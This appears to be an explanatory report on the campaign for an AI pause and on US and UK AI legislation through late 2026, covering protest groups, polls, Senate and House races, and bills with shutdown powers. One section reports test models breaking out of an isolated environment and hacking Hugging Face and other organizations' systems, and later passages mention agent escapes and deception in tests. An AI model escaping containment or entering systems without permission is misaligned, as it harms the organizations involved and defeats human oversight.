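PauseAI is a federation of national groups that wants a worldwide pause on AI development, supervised by an international agency. It recruits volunteers to protest and to lobby their representatives. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reported that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in February 2026. Miller, who leads the British group, called the march the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a newer group that campaigns against harms AI already causes.

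The British group costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in early June 2026 it had secured no funding beyond that month. Its clearest result followed an August 2025 open letter in which more than 60 UK politicians criticized Google DeepMind for not giving the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

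Attendance at the group's protests has roughly doubled every seven months, and Miller hopes for a march of a million people. At that rate, attendance would take nearly seven years to grow from 300 to a million. Miller expects a serious AI accident to bring people in much faster.

PauseAI US, a separate organization, has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. Fifty groups would cover about one House district in nine, even if each were in a different district. In April 2026, PauseAI US held a conference in Washington, where it trained volunteers and arranged for them to meet their congressional offices, according to PauseAI's *PauseCon US*.

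PauseAI Australia is much smaller, with 70 newsletter subscribers in January 2026. It says emails from its volunteers and a question at a town hall persuaded five politicians to sign a statement against developing superintelligence. Before the May 2025 election, another Australian coalition, Australians for AI Safety, used a scorecard to rate parties on whether they supported a national AI safety institute and binding rules. The government announced an institute late that year but did not adopt the binding rules. Australia had already signed an international statement in 2024 supporting such institutes, so the campaigners may have had little influence on the decision.

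ControlAI works mostly without voters. Its staff brief lawmakers one at a time and ask each to sign a public statement. In Britain, about three staff members held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures between December 2024 and May 2026. Ninety-three signatories sat in the two houses of Parliament and 32 in devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). Two members of a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote that assessment, and ControlAI commented on the draft.

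Those signatories call superintelligence a security threat and want binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but the statement they signed does not mention a ban. A later bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, proposed a ban, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and that the government declined. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

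ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had also briefed staff or members in more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada, where it had one staff member, more than 30 MPs and senators backed its call for an international ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, tries to reach voters through advertising. In March 2026 it started an $8 million campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn. An even split would give Michigan $1.6 million, while television and digital advertising for the state's Senate race alone cost $278 million that year, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). The institute's ads may have made some people think more about AI, but they did not organize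 them to vote together.

The institute also helped coordinate a declaration on AI that month. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen and several religious organizations signed it, as did the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Its 34 principles include criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm and a ban on legal personhood for AI. The teachers' union has more than 1.5 million members, but its leaders' signature does not commit those members to base their votes on AI.

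### The incidents of summer 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Until that summer, campaigners for a pause relied mostly on experts' predictions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered the systems of three organizations without permission, and Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Sanders's office cited all three companies' incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

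Sanders concluded from the incidents that the companies were losing control of their technology and had to stop. Others could conclude that the companies needed to run their tests more carefully. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that ran its evaluations, and Meta blamed a mistake in how it had set up a test.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, writing that many AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Because he had quit over these fears, it was harder for opponents of a pause to dismiss them as science fiction or marketing, as they often had. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's research on keeping AI under human control, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he called the risk from present models low. Later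 that month, current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI responded by calling for the industry to "pace" AI development. This gave politicians a milder policy to support, which worried some campaigners. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

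The warnings seem to have affected politicians more than voters. El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, endorsed a pause the day after Coxon resigned. But polls that asked voters for their single most important issue showed no surge in concern about AI between July and October.

### Michigan's Senate race

Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, had the most detailed AI platform of the three Democrats seeking Michigan's open Senate seat. She called for stronger controls on chip exports and for the government or a third party to review frontier models before release. She also proposed funding food aid and Medicaid with a tax on companies' use of AI, and requiring companies that automate jobs to pay for retraining. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* reported that she had met researchers at frontier AI companies and received donations from Anthropic employees.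 She opposed a moratorium, calling it "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated given this is a global arms race."

Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official, had concentrated on data centers. In the spring he wanted developers to guarantee jobs and sign agreements on water and energy use, according to NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections*. In July he proposed a federal agency to oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The third candidate, Representative Haley Stevens, had been less critical of the industry.

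El-Sayed beat Stevens to win the nomination in the August 4 primary. The result is weak evidence of what Democrats thought of McMorrow's safety plan, because the contest also concerned health care, campaign money and Israel, and pro-Israel super PACs spent heavily to help Stevens. Nor does it show how voters viewed a pause, because El-Sayed had not yet endorsed one.

El-Sayed backed a pause in AI development on September 9, in a video about Coxon's resignation. He said his July plan no longer went far enough, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). He told voters that the pace of development should not outrun the risk.

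In November, El-Sayed defeated Republican Mike Rogers by 51.78% to 46.23%, with 82% of the vote counted, according to Outlook India's *Abdul El-Sayed Becomes First Muslim US Senator After Michigan Win* (2026). His slogan was "money out of politics, money in your pocket, Medicare for all," and he linked Rogers to Trump's tariffs and the war in Iran. His support for a pause decided the race only if about 2.8% of voters chose him because of it and would otherwise have chosen Rogers, which is unlikely given how few people named AI as their most important issue.

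The result is better evidence that a candidate can support a pause in a competitive state and still win. Rogers's allies had plenty of money, but the best-known attacks on El-Sayed were about his religion and his views on Israel, perhaps because his support for a pause was not easy to attack. In a poll of likely Michigan voters, 61% agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, as did 60% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, helped conduct the poll.

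### William Lawrence's House race

AI was more prominent in Michigan's 7th district, around Lansing, where William Lawrence challenged the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett. Lawrence had cofounded the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group. He won the Democratic primary with less than half of the vote, while two moderates split the rest. He had campaigned for a federal moratorium on data centers and refused money from corporate political committees. But one of his volunteers named Medicare for All and Palestine as the two biggest attractions, according to Michigan Public's *William Lawrence wins Democratic primary for Michigan's 7th Congressional District* (2026).

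Two days after Coxon resigned, Lawrence called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction." He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow down while competing for customers, and that only the federal government could make them.

William Lawrence and Tom Barrett both campaigned on regulating data centers and advanced AI models, according to WKAR's *Lawrence expresses confidence in closely watched Michigan congressional race* (2026), which made the choice less obvious for voters who cared about AI. Barrett wanted local communities to decide on data centers, whereas Lawrence wanted a national halt (CBS News' *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district*). If Barrett moved toward Lawrence's position because he feared losing votes, Lawrence's campaign had some effect before anyone voted.

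Barrett led for most of election night, and Lawrence passed him only after 2 a.m., when Ingham County reported its results. The result was close enough that a small number of people voting on data centers or AI could have decided the race. The campaign's volunteers, who knocked on more than 250,000 doors before the general election, could also have decided it, as could anger about the war. Barrett blamed his loss on the worst year for Republicans in decades and said he had faced more opposing money than any other Republican in Congress.

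After winning, Lawrence said he would first open a local office and start holding town halls. According to Michigan Public's *Barrett concedes to Lawrence as Democrats net another battleground victory* (2026), his next priorities were restraining the defense budget and regulating data centers, and he did not list a pause on AI models.

### What people support when they support a pause

The poll campaigners cite most often came out on September 9, the day after Coxon's resignation, so the news is very unlikely to have influenced the results. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported a plan to pause advanced AI and "permanently prohibit the development of superintelligent programs," and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

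The question combined two policies, so respondents who wanted to ban superintelligence but keep developing today's AI had to accept or reject both. It also offered no other way to make AI safer. Other polls included such alternatives or asked about milder measures.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% for, 25% against |
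| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Polls in competitive House districts, spring 2026 | Create a federal agency to monitor AI? | 75% to 83% for |

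The two AI Policy Institute results suggest that at least 42% of its respondents preferred a ban to no action but did not prefer a ban to safety standards. A candidate like McMorrow, who proposes testing models before release, could win over many of the people who tell pollsters they want a pause. Gallup's 80% shows that most people will accept slower progress in exchange for safety, but "slower progress" is vague. None of these polls asked whether people would accept lower pensions if technology shares fell, or the loss of a better medical tool.

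None of the polls asked about a pause that China ignored, either. When CBS News asked separately about slowing AI and about staying ahead of China, most Americans wanted both. In 1982, support for the nuclear freeze fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviets might cheat. A pause would probably lose support in the same way, and its opponents would make sure voters heard about China before an election.

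### Mass membership or private briefings

ControlAI and PauseAI largely share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. ControlAI favors briefings because, it argues, most lawmakers have never had anyone explain superintelligence to them. Once some say publicly that they are worried, others can do the same with less risk of looking foolish, a process that ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) calls building common knowledge. About half of the British lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

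Messages from voters produced far fewer signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credited with only five to ten signatories. In another campaign that lgonza studied, Greenpeace gathered 223,737 voter pledges on climate, but its supporters sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates.

ControlAI compares less favorably with Friends of the Earth, whose "Big Ask" campaign began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during the campaign, and 412 MPs signed a motion supporting a climate bill. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. Over that period, the campaign averaged about ten MP signatures a month, compared with ControlAI's eight. But Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff, and the public already took climate change seriously.

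Signatures from ordinary MPs also give a campaign little influence over ministers. By lgonza's count, companies and other supporters of AI had at least 530 documented meetings with British ministers about AI over roughly the same period, while ControlAI had about one. The government's refusal to support Sobel's bill fits that pattern.

Miller argues that only deep public support can overcome this kind of lobbying. Besides the march of a million, he describes a smaller plan in which 10,000 volunteers would contact politicians whenever they dealt with AI. He wants about 20 volunteers for each MP, modeled on the American sugar industry's success in getting legislators' constituents to call them. Twenty people cannot defeat an MP, so the plan depends on the MP believing that many other voters agree with the volunteers.

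Protests carry a risk for the briefers, because lawmakers may associate the whole subject with people they consider extreme. That fear may be exaggerated. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes one participant who found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected and became more supportive of it.

The briefings have clearly been a cheaper way to collect signatures. But politicians risk little by signing, and ControlAI has not shown that its signatories would defy their party leaders or a well-funded super PAC. The gun and alcohol campaigns suggest that legislators defy such pressure when they expect voters to reward or punish them.

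### A broad coalition or one demand

A former congressman running for the House in southern Virginia wrote in The New Republic that he had planned not to mention AI for the first few months of his campaign, but voters asked him about it at every event in the first week. They were worried about their children, scams and jobs, and sometimes about extinction. A watermelon grower told him that the war was killing farmers but "these rogue bots" might kill everyone.

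He believes that people in the technology industry have made it harder to build a broad coalition by focusing on extinction and neglecting harms that voters already know. The March declaration follows his approach, since a teachers' union and a church can both sign it for their own reasons. It could also bring in Republicans, which matters because, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, the newly elected officials who favor a pause mostly come from the Democratic Party's progressive wing.

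PauseAI also welcomes people who are mainly worried about jobs or autonomous weapons, but it keeps one demand, a pause. Miller says campaigners often have short-term reasons to weaken their message, and that a group called PauseAI cannot easily do so. PauseAI US adds that the world would still be better off if it asked for a pause and got strong regulation instead.

A coalition without a single demand may split once legislators meet some of its members' demands. Congress could satisfy the parents with rules for chatbots and the unions with money for retraining, and the people who wanted to stop superintelligence would lose their allies. A single demand avoids that problem but attracts fewer people. The nuclear freeze campaign had a single demand and wide support, but the House still amended the freeze resolution until members could vote for both it and new missiles.

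### Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

McMorrow's objection to a moratorium is common among politicians of both parties. If only American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up and move ahead. If advanced AI also gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the United States would have given that advantage to a rival and could not easily regain it.

A pause's effect on the American lead over China depends partly on its length. If American companies were six months ahead, a three-month pause would leave them ahead even if China never slowed down. The pause in the Sanders bill could outlast that lead, because it would continue until a new federal agency was operating and had written safety rules, which could take years. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop other countries from developing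 superintelligence.

ControlAI wants to ban only superintelligence, so that companies could continue to develop other AI for defense and business. The first government to act would give up less than it would under a broader ban, provided that regulators could tell in advance which systems would become superintelligent. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by getting around human authorities. Officials might not know that a system could do this until a company had built it.

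Miotti's main reply is that superintelligence would endanger every country no matter who built it, so the United States would gain nothing by being first. Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, similarly argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that countries racing to put superintelligence into their armed forces could lose control of their own weapons.

Both replies assume that nobody could control superintelligence. If that is right, a lead in building it is worthless, but if the country that built it could control it, a lead might matter more than anything else. Much of the disagreement over China is therefore about whether control is possible. A government that is unsure has reason to want a mutual halt, but also to fear that the other side will cheat.

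PauseAI argues that governments could guard against cheating on a pause agreement by tracking who has enough advanced AI chips to train a frontier model, since a few companies make nearly all of these chips. Felix De Simone, a lobbyist for PauseAI US, thinks one of the group's most useful contributions is persuading Congress that such an agreement is feasible (De Simone).

Counting chips is easier than inspecting missile factories, but it would become less reliable over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a rate of algorithmic progress at which a given level of performance needs one sixty-fourth as much computing power after four years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power, and it would eventually cover computers that are much easier to hide.

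## What legislators did in response, 2025 and 2026

Congress's best-known AI vote of 2025 and 2026 kept state AI laws in force but gave AI companies no new duties. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause would have replaced every state law aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing," according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

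### Who stopped the moratorium

State officials were among the first to object. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, followed by 260 state legislators in early June and 17 Republican governors on June 27. All of them answer to voters, but they were also defending their own power to make and enforce laws.

Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that the moratorium would block state rules for chatbots. Musicians wanted to protect a 2024 Tennessee law that banned unauthorized AI imitations of performers' voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, tried to satisfy both groups. On June 29 she and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, agreed on a five-year moratorium that would spare laws protecting children and performers. But the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden"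 on AI. Child-safety groups and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon attacked the deal. Blackburn abandoned it a day later and sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the 99 who voted to remove it. Republican leaders wanted to finish the budget bill by July 4 and had so few votes to spare that they could not risk a fight over a side issue. The bill passed 51 to 50 later on the day of the amendment vote. After Blackburn left the deal, Cruz voted for her amendment too.

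It is hard to say how much of the pressure was electoral, because the vote was nearly unanimous and doesn't allow the kind of comparison that economists made for the gun votes. Two details suggest that elections mattered. Blackburn announced five weeks after the vote that she was running for governor of Tennessee. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had said two days before the vote that he would not run again. But he may have liked the policy, and one senator's vote is weak evidence either way.

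The groups that won this fight wanted states to stay free to regulate AI, and most had not asked anyone to slow its development.

### Narrower attempts to override state laws

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump signed his executive order on December 11. In it, he created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told them not to preempt those on child safety. That exception suggests that the White House had learned from the July vote to avoid a fight over child safety.

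The next serious attempt to preempt state AI laws came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. It would also have let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit against an AI company by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI opposed the draft but wrote that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

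Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier safety part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covers only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to forbid preemption altogether. WilmerHale now considers a broad federal override unlikely.

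In little more than a year, the main proposal shrank from covering nearly all AI laws for ten years to covering only a few duties for frontier developers. State officials and advocacy groups deserve much of the credit. Voters helped at least indirectly, since a legislator who blocked a child-safety law would have had trouble explaining that decision to them.

### What the state laws require

The laws that survived are modest. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks and caps fines at $1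 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed with SB 315, which WilmerHale describes as a copy of California's approach.

None of the three laws orders a slowdown. They do not limit computing power or the speed of development, and companies do not need a state's permission to train or release a model. The laws could delay a release indirectly, because a company whose framework promised to hold back a model that failed certain tests could be fined for releasing it anyway. But the company writes the framework and can revise it.

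California and New York considered stronger rules. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

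There is little sign that voters forced these laws through. Both legislatures acted before AI super PACs had targeted any candidate. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after his veto. Newsom, who has national ambitions, may have wanted a record on AI safety, but he also chose the version the industry could accept.

### The federal bills

The strongest Senate proposal on frontier AI before 2026 was a bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have created a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, including for risks from superintelligence. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where BillTrack50 (2025) recorded no further action.

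In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect people from AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, called this a "reasonable pause" in AI development. The two were trying to use the most popular local demand to slow the whole industry. Their bill went to the Commerce Committee.

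Three later bills would give the federal government power to stop work on a model or shut it down.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sanders and Greg Casar | Obernolte and Trahan | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Covered systems or companies | Pause: systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that cost over $100 million in computing to train |
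| Power to stop AI | Permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI | Temporary suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of a company | $10 million per violation per day; criminal charges for willful violations | $20 million a day |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in both chambers in September, not passed | Introduced July 23, not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | Introduced July 23, not passed |

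**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause in his bill would cover far more than the newest models. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, according to the sponsors' summary cited in Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeded 10^25 operations.

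The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The length of the pause would depend largely on the president, who would choose the department's leaders. A president who opposed the law could quickly fill the department with people who wanted weak rules, and the pause might end within months. If the Senate refused to confirm the nominees, the pause could last for years.

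The definitions are also broad. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Some people might say current models already meet that standard. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design biological weapons. Models have already deceived people in tests, so regulators would have to decide how much deception counts.

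Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the **FRONTIER Act**, which would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also need an outside organization to assess their models continuously. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

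The secretary could then stop a company from developing, releasing or using the model, even internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the government could halt work for about four and a half months before it needed a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. This emergency power would apply to one model, and other companies could keep working. A secretary who shared Trump's views might never use it.

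Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended behavior that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models. If so, it might not have covered that July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing.

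Congress could not pass both July bills as written. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Department orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which could prevent Homeland Security from acting until harm had occurred.

### Incidents, company warnings and voters

The Hugging Face attack seems to be the obvious reason for the two July bills. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the kill switch bill came days after news of the attack. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, cited the attack in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

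But legislators had written much of both bills before OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. The FRONTIER Act came from the June draft, and the printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13. The incident cannot explain why the sponsors started, though it gave them a reason to act quickly and a way to get attention.

Fear of voters doesn't explain it well either, since that spring few senior congressional staffers thought AI was among voters' main concerns. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and still wanted a single national standard, so he had his own reason to offer some federal duties on companies in exchange for preemption.

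Incidents and warnings from the industry had a clearer effect in September. A bipartisan group of ten House members cited escapes by AI agents when it asked leaders to speed up AI bills (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Some House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Sanders based his case for a pause on company leaders' admissions that they might lose control.

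Sanders is also unlikely to be acting out of fear of defeat, since he won reelection comfortably in 2024 and does not face voters again until 2030. Possible presidential candidates offer better evidence of electoral pressure. The Los Angeles Times reported that several of them, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, hurried to publish AI plans that September. They presumably expected Democratic primary voters to ask about AI in 2028, though a plan commits them to very little.

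The White House relied on voluntary commitments. Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that "we will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press. Trump called this "self-policing." The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, but no company can be fined for breaking it.

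The accord came five weeks before the midterms, so Trump may have wanted something to show worried voters. But three of the six executives had already publicly asked for a slower pace, and that alone could have led to a signing ceremony.

By early December, voters had prompted many speeches, plans and introduced bills on frontier AI, but no binding federal requirement. Their influence was easier to see in data center policy, where Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted permits. Even the congressional bill to speed up energy and data center projects included protections for electricity customers as introduced, according to Crowell & Moring. Legislators were offering voters relief from high electricity bills while making these projects easier to build.

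### The Congress that begins in January 2027

All of these bills will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The election has already led Trahan to start rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, require more incident reports, and make companies disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

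Voters deserve some credit for the stronger draft, mainly because they elected more Democrats. Trahan needs fewer Republican votes in the House than she did in July, even if most people voted for her party because of prices or the war.

Legislation will be harder to pass in the Senate, where Democrats will still need at least four Republicans to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, and only a few Republicans have sponsored or cosponsored bills to regulate frontier AI. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward lighter rules. The Cato Institute, which published his article, generally opposes regulation, but his point about the veto applies to anyone who wants a law before 2029.

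Trump is open to some kinds of AI law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children, prevent electricity prices from surging and respect intellectual property, among other things. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to fit their proposals into that framework. A bill on chatbots or electricity prices would therefore have a better chance than one that lets officials suspend a frontier model.

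A larger bargain could override state AI laws in exchange for federal safety requirements, much as food companies accepted mandatory federal labels in 2016 to escape Vermont's stricter ones. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws. If neither side compromises, companies will continue to face different laws in different states.

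Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because they would lose authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI, to remain Democratic leader. Schumer has not taken a position. The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties, but the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so its supporters must satisfy two sets of leaders.

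The new majorities can investigate without Republican votes or the president's signature. Democrats plan hearings on chip exports and on how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A subpoena could produce evidence that helps a later bill or pressures a company to delay a release, though it cannot stop a training run.

States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and attorneys general in several states have promised to enforce existing laws against AI companies. In Washington, a new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze and costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the group, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. To get a pause while Trump is president, the group would have to persuade him to sign it or win over dozens of Republicans.
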